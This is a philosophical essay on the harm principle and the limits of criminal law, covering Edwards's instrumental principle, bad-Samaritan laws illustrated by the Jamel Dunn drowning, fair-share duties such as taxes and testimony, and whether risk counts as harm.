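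Edwards gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. If the law bans only harmful trespass, there are 1,000 careful intrusions a year. None of the intruders expects to harm anyone, but 2% of the intrusions cause an injury, perhaps because an owner thought to be on holiday is at home. That makes 20 injuries. If the law bans all trespass, many would-be intruders stay away and there are only 300 intrusions. At the same rate, these cause 6 injuries, so the wider ban prevents 14 injuries a year. Edwards would add the benefit to householders who would otherwise have spent money on locks or felt less able to enjoy their homes.

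We must weigh these benefits against the harm of enforcement. Of the 300 remaining intruders, 294 hurt nobody but can still be convicted under the wider ban. If the police catch one in ten, about 29 people a year will get a criminal record for a harmless visit. Whether this is worth 14 fewer injuries depends on how serious the injuries and the convictions are. The ban looks sensible if the injuries are broken bones and the courts impose small fines, but not if the injuries are bruises and people who are convicted usually lose their jobs.

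The result also depends on how people respond to the ban. If the wider ban reduced intrusions only to 950, it would prevent one injury, while about 93 harmless intruders a year would acquire criminal records. The ban could even increase injuries. If it discouraged careful intruders but not reckless ones, so that 7% of the 300 visits went wrong, there would be 21 injuries, one more than before. An instrumental constraint would then forbid the ban, although napping in a stranger's bed would be no less wrong.

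Edwards is not troubled by this dependence on estimates. He says governments also have to estimate the effects of a tax cut, and that finding out by trying is sometimes too risky. Critics also object that the calculation gives the wrong reason for the law. They say we forbid strangers to sleep in your bed because it wrongs you, not because some other intruder might frighten a pensioner. Edwards answers that his principle is not meant to explain why trespass is wrong. It allows the wrong to count as a reason for the law, but not as a sufficient reason unless the law will also prevent harm. This is a good answer, since a necessary condition does not have to be the whole explanation.

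However, the case does not fully separate the two principles because, as Edwards acknowledges, a loose act-centred principle can also allow the wider ban. Each visit carried a 2% chance of injury, and the intruder had no good reason to impose that risk on someone else. To separate the principles, we need a case of coercing someone whose conduct creates no unjustified risk.

### Using one person to stop another

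A law that bans all trespass to reduce injuries punishes some careful intruders so that careless ones will stay at home. Ripstein objects, in a passage that Edwards quotes, that this conflicts with the liberal ideal of individual responsibility. In his view, the state may not forbid conduct that interferes with nobody merely because the ban makes you or someone else less likely to commit a genuine crime. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner (2012), in *Prevention and Criminalization*, object on similar grounds to censuring and punishing a person in order to prevent harm that might follow if her conduct were legal. They think this treats her merely as a means to other people's ends.

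Edwards replies that we use people as means all the time. He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a traveller pays a ticket-seller only to get a ticket. The traveller would treat a ticket machine in much the same way. He does nothing wrong, provided that he also respects the seller as someone with projects of his own, which includes accepting limits on how he may treat the seller. He would be acting wrongly if he punched the seller and took the ticket.

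On Edwards's view, lawmakers can show the same respect by accepting two further principles. They may criminalise conduct only if it is morally wrong, and only if the people who engage in it deserve punishment. If they follow both, they use the careful intruder to prevent harm, but not as a *mere* means. Edwards adds that also requiring the law to prevent harm can only give people more protection. A lawmaker who drops this requirement would be free to punish the intruder for no benefit.

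A critic might reply that respecting some limits does not excuse us for ignoring others. The traveller who punches the ticket-seller cannot defend himself by saying that he didn't kill him. Edwards accepts this, but says that the traveller breaks a limit we already recognise, whereas someone who adds the instrumental principle to the other two is only adding a limit. He also denies that the principle licenses longer sentences for deterrence. Deciding what to make punishable is separate from deciding how much to punish a particular offender, and fairness may require judges to consider only blameworthiness when sentencing.

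The reply succeeds for trespass. The intruder knew he had no business in the house, so he can hardly complain that the state is using him as a mere tool when it forbids him to enter. But the reply succeeds because what he did was wrong, and the instrumental principle by itself does not require lawmakers to check for wrongdoing. It would permit them to punish an innocent activity if doing so prevented enough harm.

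### Carrot juice and daisies

Husak and Duff, among others, complain that the instrumental principle rules out hardly anything. Edwards illustrates the worry with an example from Hamish Stewart. Suppose many people find the thought of others drinking carrot juice so traumatic that they can no longer get on with their lives. A ban on carrot juice would then prevent harm. Edwards adds that a ban on picking daisies would also prevent harm, since it would save a few people from back injuries and keep others away from flowers they are allergic to. Tadros has observed that even a ban on sex would prevent some harm, because some of the relationships it prevented would have turned out badly.

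The danger also arises in real debates about prohibition. Bernard Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argued that supporters of prohibition had moved from moral arguments to arguments about harm. A principle that treats any amount of harm as enough to justify prohibition would not restrain them much.

One could again block the ban with the rule that lawmakers may criminalise only wrongful conduct, since drinking carrot juice is not wrong. But Edwards thinks the instrumental principle would be redundant if another principle had to block every absurd law, so he adds two conditions to it.

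The first is a condition of necessity, which requires lawmakers to consider whether any other way of preventing the same harm is morally better than criminalisation, all things considered. The mere existence of an alternative does not rule out criminalisation. The state could prevent many crimes by sending part of the population to a labour camp, but that option does not make ordinary criminal law impermissible. If an advertising campaign would prevent the harm just as well, at much lower cost and without punishing anyone, the state should probably run the campaign instead. Feinberg's principle included a similar condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as requiring that there is probably "no other means" of a suitable kind.

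This condition can change the verdict on trespass. Suppose a campaign to persuade people to lock their doors would reduce the 1,000 intrusions to 400. At the same 2% rate, there would be eight injuries, and no harmless intruder would get a criminal record. The wider ban prevents 14 injuries compared with doing nothing, but only two compared with the campaign. It would be hard to justify 29 convictions a year to prevent two injuries.

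The second condition is proportionality, which compares the law with doing nothing. The least bad way to prevent a harm may still be worse than putting up with it. Edwards imagines a harmful religious practice that the state could stop in only two ways. It could allow private contractors to round up all the believers and lock them in individual cells, or it could ban the practice and spend enormous sums on enforcement. The ban is better than the cells, so it may pass the test of necessity, but it could still be disproportionate.

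To judge whether a law is proportionate, we have to consider the size and likelihood of the harms it causes and prevents, and the moral difference between them. When officials punish someone, they do harm, often intentionally. Without the law, they would merely fail to prevent the harm it would have stopped. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, a law may be disproportionate even though it prevents more harm than it causes. Some philosophers deny that this distinction matters, or that it applies to states. Others think harm to wrongdoers counts for less, which would make some laws proportionate even though they cause more harm than they prevent. Edwards leaves these disputes open.

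The two conditions easily rule out a ban in the daisy example, since the injuries are few and anyone worried about them can take care. They probably rule out a ban on carrot juice in most circumstances too, because counselling is kinder than prosecution. But suppose that no treatment works, millions of people are traumatised and only a few hundred like carrot juice. A ban with small fines might then meet both conditions. To block it, Edwards would have to appeal to the innocence of drinking carrot juice after all, or stop counting distress that people feel only because they dislike how others live. Mill took the second course when he refused to treat such distress as a ground for interference.

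Edwards's conditions are an improvement because they bring part of the question of whether coercion is justified into the harm principle itself. But the protection they give people depends on the alternatives to coercion and on how much harm is at stake. The necessity condition protects the water company's filter only while the town has tankers to rely on. Once they run out, the proportionality condition will not protect it if hundreds of lives are at stake.

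### Rules that condemn nobody

Much of the law coerces people without condemning them. Gonçalo Almeida Ribeiro (2017), in *A Pluralist Case for the Harm Principle*, complains of a "criminalist bias" in discussions of the principle. He thinks it also covers regulation, taxes and the refusal to enforce certain contracts, all of which involve coercion at some point. Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion*, likewise says the state claims the right to coerce people in the tax code and the law of private debts. The state can take money you owe from your wages whether or not you agree that you should pay. John Gardner, commenting on Ashworth and Zedner, points out that the law can make conduct more expensive without making it a crime, as it does by taxing alcohol and tobacco.

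Edwards's answer to the charge of using people does not carry over to these cases. His lawmakers showed respect for the intruder by checking that he had acted wrongly and deserved punishment. If the town orders the water company to give up its filter, it cannot show the company respect in this way, because the company has done nothing wrong and nobody says that it deserves punishment. If we applied Edwards's two further principles to all coercion, they would rule out the order and any other burden on people whose conduct was innocent before the law intervened. If we apply them only to criminal law, as Edwards does, they support neither the company nor the town.

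One might answer that refusing the filter becomes wrong once a law requires the company to hand it over. Duff develops a similar idea in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*. He holds that a criminal conviction expresses censure, which is truthful only if the conduct was wrong before lawmakers made it a crime. The conduct need not have been wrong before there was any law at all. Nobody can evade a tax where there is no tax system, but once a legitimate one exists, evasion breaches a civic duty, and the state may then make it a crime.

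Duff defends this view against a case of Tadros's. In a city where many people misuse knives, it may not be wrong to carry one for protection. Advice and a regulation with an administrative penalty both fail to persuade enough people to leave their knives at home, and only a criminal ban succeeds. Once the ban has made the streets safer, people no longer need knives to defend themselves, so carrying one becomes wrong. Tadros concludes that the state may sometimes criminalise conduct that was not wrong beforehand. Duff replies that a regulation against carrying knives would already make it wrong to carry one without needing it for self-defence, and that the criminal law would only punish breaches of that regulation.

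This may explain why the state can punish people who break the regulation, but not why it could impose the regulation on them. Someone who would never hurt anyone can fairly ask why she must leave her knife at home because of what other people do with theirs. Telling her that breaking the law would be wrong does not answer her question, because she is asking what justifies the law. Speed limits raise the same difficulty, because they also bind an expert who could speed safely along a deserted road. Edwards observes that banning only dangerous driving would not slow down novices, who think they are experts. The expert's speeding is wrong because the limit is justified, so its wrongness cannot help justify the limit.

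Both writers make a point about burdens that offers a better defence. Edwards says that the speed limit may be justified if it places a reasonably low burden on drivers who create no risk. Duff says that a regulation creates a civic duty if it serves the common good and citizens can properly be expected to accept the burden. The expert driver loses a few minutes, but on other days he is a pedestrian whom the limit protects from novices. The woman who leaves her knife at home benefits when everyone else does the same. We can explain these rules to the people they bind by pointing to what those people gain as well as what they give up, and this respects them whether or not they have done anything wrong.

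This defence is much stronger for a general rule than for an order that singles someone out. The water company bears the whole burden of saving the town, and it may never need a similar favour. The town could reduce the unfairness by paying for the filter and returning it afterwards. Even then, the company could object that it was going about its business when the town used its property to undo someone else's crime.

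Governments cannot avoid the charge by calling a measure regulatory. Duff notes in *A Criminal Law for Citizens* that many of the 1,750 new offences since 1997 belong to statutes that set requirements and make it a crime not to meet them. A company that breaches a licence condition may therefore still face condemnation. UKRI's research project description, *Preventive Justice*, points to orders that courts impose in civil proceedings but that carry severe criminal penalties for breach. It warns that civil measures as burdensome as punishment also need adequate justification and principled limits.

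The clumsiness argument may be of little help here. Tadros argued that the instrumental principle is paradoxical. If it is wrong to stop anyone from doing something unless this prevents harm, then someone who harmlessly stops you from whistling acts wrongly, but it would usually also be wrong to stop him, since stopping a harmless act prevents no harm. Edwards avoids the paradox by limiting the principle to clumsy tools, so that it does not apply to preventive acts that are harmless or whose harmful effects we can control.

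That is a reasonable solution, but it means the more precise the coercion, the less the argument restricts it. A licensing scheme covering thousands of businesses is imprecise, because it will drive some useful firms out of the market and discourage others from entering, and nobody can say in advance which. On this argument, the scheme must prevent enough harm to make up for that. An order to one company to lend one filter for a month, with compensation, is much more precise, because the officials know who will bear the burden and roughly how heavy it will be.

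So the company's best objection to the order is that the town has no claim on the company's help, and that the state may not create one by force simply because the help would be useful. This is a stronger objection than calling the law a blunt instrument, but it would lose most of its force if the company already had an enforceable duty to help, since the order would then only make the company do what it already owed the town.

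## Failing to prevent harm: rescue, testimony and taxes

Mill thought that people owe each other some kinds of help and that the law may make them give it. In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, he lists positive acts that a person "may rightfully be compelled to perform", including giving evidence in court, taking a fair share in the common defence or in other joint work that society needs, and saving a fellow creature's life. He adds that people can cause evil by inaction as well as by action and are accountable for the injury either way. But he wanted society to be much more cautious about compelling people to act, and he treated making them answer for "not preventing evil" as an exception to the rule that they answer for the evil they do.

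An *omission* is a failure to do something one could have done, such as rescuing or warning someone. Mill's list is awkward for the harm-causation view because we would ordinarily say that someone who fails to save a life has let a person die, not killed them. We could fit the list to the harm principle in three ways. We could say that omissions cause harm. We could say that an omission violates a right to be helped, and that this violation is itself a harm. Or we could conclude, as Lyons did, that Mill never required the person coerced to have caused any harm.

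### Whether the boys at the pond caused a death

On 9 July 2017, five teenage boys watched Jamel Dunn drown in a pond in Florida. They laughed at him and filmed him for two minutes while he screamed for help, and none of them called the emergency services (Hunt, 2021, *The Legitimacy and Limits of Punishing "Bad Samaritans"*).

If one of the boys had called in time, Dunn might have lived, so his death depended partly on what they failed to do. But he would also have drowned if the boys had been somewhere else. Someone who pushes a man into a pond leaves him worse off than if they had never met, but the boys did not leave Dunn worse off in that way.

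This reason for denying that they caused his death isn't conclusive. Suppose a gangster hires a gunman and keeps another in reserve in case the first loses his nerve. If the first gunman had never been born, the victim would have died anyway, yet the first gunman plainly causes the death when he fires. He seems to differ from the boys in that a bullet travels from his gun to the victim, while nothing passed from the boys to Dunn. The boys' failure to call may therefore qualify as a cause if it is enough that the harm would not have happened had someone behaved differently, but not if a physical process must run from the cause to the harm.

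In a 1980 article, *Bad Samaritanism and the Causation of Harm*, the philosopher Eric Mack denied that omissions cause harm. Hunt summarises two of his arguments. The first is that if failures to act can be causes, we have no principled way to limit which failures count. Like the boys, everyone else in Florida failed to call for help. The second is that even if a call would have saved Dunn, the other circumstances, such as the depth of the water and his exhaustion, may still have been sufficient to cause his death.

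The argument about the other circumstances is the weaker one. The water was enough to kill Dunn only if nobody pulled him out, so a full explanation of his death has to mention that nobody did. But that is true of everyone in the population, so the argument again counts too many people as causes.

A common answer is that an omission counts as a cause only when the person was supposed to act. If your neighbour promises to water your plant while you are away and forgets, you will say that he killed it, but you will not say that of the postman, who did not water it either. This fits the way we talk, but it makes the causal claim depend on a duty. We would need to know whether the boys had a duty to help Dunn before we could say that they caused his death, so we could not use the causal claim to prove the duty.

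Andrew Simester holds that an omission can cause an outcome. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, replies that Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes rather than as a separate ground for holding people responsible for results. The alternative is attractive. If a father stands by while his child drowns, a court could hold him responsible simply because he is the father, without first settling a dispute in metaphysics. But adopting it means giving up the harm-causation view as strictly stated, because the law would then be coercing the father over a death he did not cause.

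### A right to be rescued

Some liberals avoid the dispute about causes by changing the definition of harm. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* defines "wrongful harm" to include failing in a positive duty to help someone. On this definition, the boys harmed Dunn if they had a duty to help him, and we do not have to decide what caused his death.

Mill might have accepted something similar. Tunick cites Mill's essay on the French philosopher Auguste Comte, where Mill argued that anyone who enjoys the advantages of society leads others to expect the customary kindnesses from him, and deserves moral blame if he disappoints them without just cause. Mill added that in an improving society the domain of duty "is always widening". But blame is much milder than a criminal conviction, and a right that expands with custom could come to cover a great deal.

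Joel Feinberg held that the criminal law must protect individual moral rights, so to defend a law against failing to rescue, he had to show that the person in danger has a right to be rescued. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he argued that some people do have this right. According to *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005), he concluded that the criminal law may punish a random bystander who could easily have rescued a stranger in serious peril but did not.

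Feinberg's argument, as Hunt explains it, relies on a distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. You owe a perfect duty to a particular person, who has a matching right against you. An imperfect duty has no particular recipient. You ought to help some of the world's needy, for instance, but no particular one of them has a right to your help. Dunn was a particular man drowning in front of the boys, so they had a perfect duty to try to save him, and he had a right to their help.

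Hunt thinks the distinction fails when two people are drowning and a bystander can save only one. Feinberg answers that each has a right that the bystander save as many as possible. But then it is hard to see how the person left to drown differs from one of the many distant people whom a donor cannot reach, and Feinberg gives those people no right. Hunt draws on the philosopher Peter Unger, who argued that neither distance nor the number of other possible rescuers matters morally.

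This is a problem for Feinberg's theory, but not for his verdict on the pond, where there was one victim and any of the five boys could have called for help. Unger's point about numbers even strengthens the case against the boys, because none of them could excuse himself by saying that the other four could have called too.

On Lyons's reading of Mill, compelling someone need only prevent harm; the person need not have caused harm or violated a right. In *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders points to another passage that may justify compulsion even when no one's rights have been violated. In chapter four of *On Liberty*, Mill requires each person not to injure certain interests of others and to bear a share of the "labours and sacrifices" needed to protect society and its members. Saunders thinks the duty to bear a share is what justifies compelling people to testify or to carry out easy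 rescues.

The argument that people can be required to do their share of work that protects everyone suits testimony well, because courts protect everyone and depend on witnesses. It suits rescue less well, because someone alone on a beach with a drowning swimmer has nobody to share the work with.

However we fit the list to the principle, we still need to know when people have a duty to help. Mill took this for granted when he wrote that society may hold people responsible for neglecting such acts "whenever it is obviously a man's duty" to do them.

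### What the law asks of bystanders

A *bad-Samaritan law*, as the philosopher Heidi Malm defines it, obliges people, "on pain of criminal punishment", to provide easy rescues and other aid to those in grave peril. *Good-Samaritan laws*, by contrast, protect rescuers from being sued. *Against Samaritan Laws* (Melkevik, 2018) uses Malm's definition and argues that bad-Samaritan laws are a mistake.

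*The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib, 1980) reports that common-law countries impose no duty to rescue unless a special relationship links the rescuer to the person in danger. Weinrib traces the rule to the distinction between inflicting harm and failing to prevent it, which he says reflects "deeply rooted intuitions about causation". According to the textbook chapter *Omissions*, the rule applies in American criminal law even if the bystander could help at no risk to herself and the other person may die. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2009) also found no general duty to intervene in Irish law.

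*Criminal Liability for Omissions* (2000) lists as exceptions people who caused the danger, people who had agreed to carry out the rescue, and husbands and fathers. Each of these people either caused the emergency or had a connection to the person in danger before it began. The boys at the pond had not caused Dunn's emergency and had no earlier connection to him. The state attorney's office did not charge them with failing to help him, because no Florida law "compels an individual to render, request or seek aid for a person in distress".

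By contrast, Article 223-6 of the French penal code makes it an offence to deliberately withhold help from a person in peril when one could give it without risk to oneself or others. People can comply by acting themselves or by calling for help, and the maximum penalty is normally five years in prison. Under this law, the boys at the pond could have been imprisoned for not phoning for help.

Twelve days after Dunn died, the French philosopher Anne Dufourmantelle drowned near Saint-Tropez while trying to save two children in a dangerous sea. A lifeguard later rescued the children. Hunt contrasts her heroism with the boys' conduct. French law did not require her to take that risk, and calling the lifeguard would probably have been enough.

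A few American states have bad-Samaritan laws too. Vermont requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, if they can do so without endangering themselves or neglecting important duties to others. The maximum fine is $100, as Melkevik notes. Vermont and France both punish people for failing to carry out an easy rescue, but France treats the offence as far more serious.

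### An argument for enforcing easy rescue

The best case for these laws is an argument with four premises.

1. Someone who can save another person from death or grave injury at small cost to herself has a duty to do so.
2. She owes this duty to the person in danger.
3. Other people may enforce duties of this kind, if necessary by threatening a penalty.
4. Making someone do what she already owes to another person does not treat her as a mere means to that person's good.

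If all four are true, the law may compel easy rescue, and the rescuer cannot object that the law is using her as a tool. The argument does not require that she caused the danger or that her failure to act would cause the harm.

Hardly anyone denies that the boys should have made the call, so a duty to rescue at small sacrifice looks secure, but small sacrifices can add up. In 1972, Peter Singer argued that if we must muddy our clothes to pull a child out of a shallow pond, we must also give to famine relief, since in both cases we can prevent a death without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. Hunt asks whether the boys, if they owed Dunn a phone call, also owed $100 to a starving child abroad. If so, they would owe the same to a second child and a third, and the total cost would soon no longer be small.

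The philosopher Garrett Cullity proposed that the duty to help strangers ends once a person's contributions add up to a certain total sacrifice. He thinks that someone who has reached this limit and comes across a person drowning should still rescue them, and count the sacrifice towards the total. Hunt objects that this sort of limit is arbitrary, and that Cullity is really only saying that we have good reasons to rescue people.

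Hunt may be right about the theory, but a law against ignoring people in mortal danger can work without it. Legislators often have to draw a line, and its exact position can be arbitrary even when the cases far from it are clear. Making a phone call is clearly a small burden, while giving away most of one's income is clearly a large one. Few people come across a drowning stranger even once, so the burdens of this duty will hardly ever add up.

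The premise that the rescuer owes her duty to the person in danger is also plausible. If the boys ever apologise, they should apologise to Dunn's family, not to the citizens of Florida. A competent swimmer who knows the risks can also release a bystander from the duty by telling him not to interfere. This suggests that the bystander owes the duty to the swimmer, since only the person to whom we owe a duty can release us from it.

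Jeremy Waldron defends a similar view of the original Good Samaritan. In the biblical story, two temple officials from Jerusalem pass by a man whom robbers have left by the road, and a Samaritan stops to help him. Jews and Samaritans were divided by religion and ethnicity, so Waldron (2000), in *On the Road*, concludes that we can owe such help to a person simply as a human being, without belonging to the same community. He also notes that Jesus tells the story to a lawyer, as a story about legal obligation, and he sees no reason to treat the duty as purely moral. The story is slim evidence about what a modern state may enforce. But Waldron is right that the law is capable of securing a response to an immediate and obvious danger. (The Samaritan also paid for the victim's stay at an inn, which no bad-Samaritan law would require.)

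It is harder to show that other people may enforce the duty. Someone who promises to come to your birthday party and then stays home has broken a duty to you, but you may not send your brother to drag him there. So a duty is not enforceable just because it is owed to a particular person.

Suppose, though, that a child is drowning beside a jetty and a man is sitting on the only lifebelt. A woman with a broken arm asks him to throw it and he refuses. Surely she may push him off the belt. If she cannot throw it herself, it seems she may also threaten him until he does. Unlike in the party case, the child will die without help, and nobody can make up for the failure afterwards.

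In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), Victor Tadros argues that it is generally wrong to use people as a means, but that we may make a person serve an end if he has an enforceable duty to serve it. This supports the step from enforceable duties to permissible force, but it doesn't settle which duties are enforceable. The jetty example suggests that a duty to save a life at little burden to oneself is one of them.

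Hunt objects that even if everyone agreed that a bad-Samaritan law would be good, someone would still have to explain what gives the state the right to impose it. The philosopher Christopher Wellman tried to derive the state's authority from rescue. He argued that states provide vital benefits that nobody could secure without coercion, and that other people's urgent needs can override a person's normal control over her own affairs. A. John Simmons denied that this creates a moral duty to obey the law, and Hunt agrees. Hunt suggests that many liberal states rest their authority on reciprocity, the idea that people who benefit from a shared enterprise should do their part in it.

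This objection is weaker if the person in danger has a right to be rescued. Florida has the authority to punish someone who pushes a man into a pond, because the man has a right not to be pushed. If he also has a right to have bystanders phone for help when he is drowning, it would be odd for the state to lack the authority to protect that right.

The woman on the jetty used force to save the child, but punishing the boys could not have saved Dunn. The state therefore has to justify punishment by arguing that the threat of it will make other bystanders act, and that the threat will soon stop working if it is never carried out. So it matters whether such laws work and whether they bring the greater evils that Mill warned of.

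In *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, Volokh (1999) argues that people do not divide neatly into good and bad Samaritans, and that a duty to rescue or report can discourage some of them from cooperating. For example, a witness might run away from a stabbing and feel ashamed the next morning. If she had no duty to report it, she can go to the police and describe the attacker. If she had such a duty, she would have to confess to an offence first, and she may well keep quiet. A bad-Samaritan law could therefore help some victims during an attack but make it harder to catch the attackers. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by promising not to prosecute people who come forward late.

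Volokh's worry also gives lawmakers a reason to keep penalties low, since a witness who failed to help is more likely to come forward if she risks a $100 fine than if she risks five years in prison. Severe penalties may also be unfair, because a long prison sentence would burden a bystander far more than a five-minute rescue would have. This does not rule them out, since she could have avoided the sentence by helping, and someone may have died because she refused. But the case for enforcing the duty does not by itself justify severe penalties.

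The remaining premise is about using people. *Omissions, Acts, and the Duty to Rescue* (2017) appeals to a "means principle" that prohibits others from appropriating our bodies and property for the general good. The chapter uses the same principle to explain why people generally have no duty to rescue. The principle is persuasive when the sacrifice is large. For example, you may keep both kidneys even if a stranger will die without one of them and you could manage with the other.

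However, the chapter applies the means principle to people who have no duty to act. If the man on the jetty already has a duty to throw the child the lifebelt, the woman who makes him throw it is no more using him as a mere tool than a court is when it makes a debtor pay. So the means principle does not refute the claim that we may enforce existing duties. The disagreement is about whether the man has such a duty, and in that respect his case is much more like the debtor's than like the kidney case.

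The argument therefore shows that the law may compel people who have not caused harm, but only when they know that particular individuals are in grave danger and they can relieve that danger with little burden to themselves. Even then, it may be wiser not to compel them.

### Taxes, juries and witnesses

Taxes and jury service need a different justification, because a life rarely depends on one person's contribution. Suppose a town of 10,000 people needs £1,000,000 for a flood wall and charges each resident £100. If one resident evades the tax, the town can still build the wall if everyone else pays about a penny more.

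Tunick argues that a tax evader does cause harm, because he increases the burden on everyone else, and no one else's choice comes between the evasion and the extra burden. He admits that the effect of a single evasion may be imperceptible, but points to the combined effect of many. If 2,000 residents evade the tax, each of the others has to pay £125, which is a perceptible loss.

But Tunick's account does not explain what is wrong with the lone evader. Losing a penny is too small a harm to justify a law, but his neighbours still have a good complaint, because he relies on a wall they paid for while refusing to pay his share. They could make the same complaint if a windfall covered the missing £100 and nobody lost anything. His conduct is wrong because it is unfair. Mill seems to have thought about it this way, since he wrote of a person's "fair share" in work that is necessary to the society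 "of which he enjoys the protection".

Jury service is an even clearer example. If a juror fails to turn up, the court usually calls the next person on the list, and the trial goes ahead much as it would have. The absent juror has probably not harmed the defendant or the victim. But someone else has to serve in his place, and he still benefits from a court system that depends on people turning up for jury service.

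Fair shares also limit what each person must do. Under Liam Murphy's theory of beneficence, as Hunt describes it, nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Applied to the flood wall, this means that each honest resident still owes only £100 when 2,000 others refuse to pay, which leaves the town £200,000 short. Compelling the evaders to pay gets the town its wall and protects willing contributors from being asked for more than their fair share.

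The same limit to one's own share would be absurd in a rescue. Suppose two children are drowning in a shallow pool and two adults are standing beside it. One adult walks away. The other pulls out one child, decides he has done his half of the work, and goes home. Nearly everyone would say he should have gone back for the second child. Hunt makes a related objection to Murphy. On Murphy's view, someone who had already given his full share to charity would owe nothing to a man like Dunn. Murphy concedes that we may have to treat rescue as a good rule of thumb.

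The duty to rescue can require more than the duty to contribute, because a rescuer may have to do more than her share if others refuse to help, while a taxpayer owes only his share. But the duty to rescue applies only when someone is in grave danger, whereas a taxpayer must pay even if his own contribution makes no noticeable difference. The duties also apply to different people. A tourist who has never paid anything towards the town must still call for help when she sees someone drowning, but the town cannot summon her for jury service.

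The argument from fair shares is weak where people may not have asked for the benefits. Simmons and others object that giving people something does not always oblige them to pay for it. If your neighbours hire a brass band to play in your street every Sunday, you do not owe them a contribution just because you can hear it. The argument is stronger for defences against floods or invasion, because almost everyone needs them and the town cannot easily leave out the houses of those who refuse to pay. Even so, it can justify only burdens that fall on people generally, or that each person has a fair chance of bearing.

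The duty to testify is partly a duty to contribute a fair share and partly a duty to rescue. Everyone benefits from courts that can summon witnesses, so appearing when summoned is part of a person's fair share. But a court cannot replace a witness as easily as a juror. If only one person saw the accused elsewhere at the time of the murder, she can save him from a wrongful conviction by testifying, so her position is much like that of a bystander who can throw a lifebelt to a drowning person.

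Tunick again looks for a harm that the silent witness causes. He suggests that if a court releases a dangerous suspect for lack of evidence, the suspect's victims suffer because they wanted justice or now live in fear. That may be true in some cases, but a witness must testify even if the victim has forgiven the accused and nobody fears him. Courts also compel witnesses before anyone knows which side their evidence will help. The duty to testify makes more sense as a contribution to a system that protects everybody.

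### Carla's silence

Carla, who knows that Alan plans to poison the town's well, is in much the same position as the boys at the pond. She did nothing to create the danger, but she can remove it with a phone call.

One difference is that Alan's crime will cause the harm. In 1997, a student called David Cash walked away while his friend was attacking a seven-year-old girl in a Nevada casino, and the friend murdered her. Waldron mentions Cash as an example of the self-interest that the parable condemns. Cash could not have defended himself by saying that the killing was his friend's decision, since nobody was accusing him of the killing. Carla's duty is likewise to warn the town, which she can do whatever Alan decides. Her silence would not reduce his guilt either. According to Stark, Simester holds that one person's failure to prevent an outcome cannot relieve another of causal responsibility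 for it.

The argument for enforcing easy rescue therefore applies to her. The townspeople are in mortal danger, she knows it, and she could easily warn them. She owes them a warning, so the law may threaten her with a penalty if she keeps quiet. Someone who holds the harm-causation view can agree only by counting her silence as a cause of the deaths, and the most plausible reason to count it is that she had a duty to speak. It is simpler to say that the law may coerce her because she has that duty.

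The verdict depends on the facts. If Alan had threatened to kill Carla's children, warning the town might no longer be a small cost, and the law should at least excuse her for hesitating. If she had only heard a rumour in a pub, a penalty for silence would encourage people to inform on their neighbours over idle talk, the sort of greater evil that worried Mill. And if she learned of the plan on Monday but could not bring herself to call the police until Wednesday, the law should not punish the delay, because fear of punishment could stop her from calling at all, and the town needs her to call before Alan reaches the well.

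## Harmless acts that create risk or help others do harm

Carla did nothing, but many other people who have hurt nobody do something dangerous or help a dangerous person. *Is risk a harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) gives the examples of a driver who races down a residential street where children are playing, a doctor who operates under the influence of alcohol, and a pilot who flies a plane full of passengers without enough sleep. With luck, nobody is hurt in any of these cases.

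The harm-causation view covers conduct that risks causing harm, so it lets the law coerce people whose risky acts turn out to be harmless. A view that left out risk would be useless for prevention. A driver has to know what a speeding law requires before he turns into the street, when nobody knows whether a child will run out. Until one does, his conduct is the same whether the drive will end in a death or safely at home. If the law forbade only drives that end in a death, he could not tell whether he was obeying it, and the police could stop him only after he had hit someone.

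In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that conduct leaves the protected sphere when it creates a "definite risk of damage". He contrasted this with "merely contingent" or "constructive" injury, such as the loss to society when a man drinks away abilities that might have been useful to others. Mill thought drunkenness was ordinarily no business of the legislature, but he would place a man once convicted of violence while drunk under a special restriction and penalise him if he was found drunk again, even if he had hit nobody the second time. Mill's reason was that getting drunk, for someone whom drink makes violent, "is a crime against others."

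### Whether a risk is already a harm

Some philosophers argue that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm, which would bring dangerous conduct under the harm principle more directly. They test the idea on *pure risks*, which never lead to the harm and which the possible victim never learns about. *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman who goes into her sleeping housemate's room, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her, and never does it again. No bullet fires and the housemate sleeps on. Almost everyone would agree that this was wrong, but it is not obvious that the housemate is worse off.

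Finkelstein thinks that risk is a harm. Bowen takes her reason to be that people want not to be at risk, so putting them at risk frustrates a desire. Bowen replies that we want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid the harms they may lead to. A man who wants snow only so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he doesn't ski. Similarly, the housemate loses nothing if her desire to avoid the risk is frustrated but the bullet never comes. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based account but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

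John Oberdiek argues that risks take away options. If someone hides a trap in a field, stepping there is no longer an acceptable option for you, even if you never go near it. But Bowen points out that this cannot explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette with a baby, who has no autonomous choices to lose. The same problem arises with the sleeping housemate, who was not choosing anything.

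Bowen's best argument against counting risk as a harm uses an electric shock that does 100 units of harm. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of the shock and another to a 25% chance. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first victim suffers 50 units and the second 25 before either is shocked. If both then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although surely they have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that the shock absorbs the earlier harm, so both totals are 100. But then the same shock makes the first victim only 50 units worse off and the second 75.

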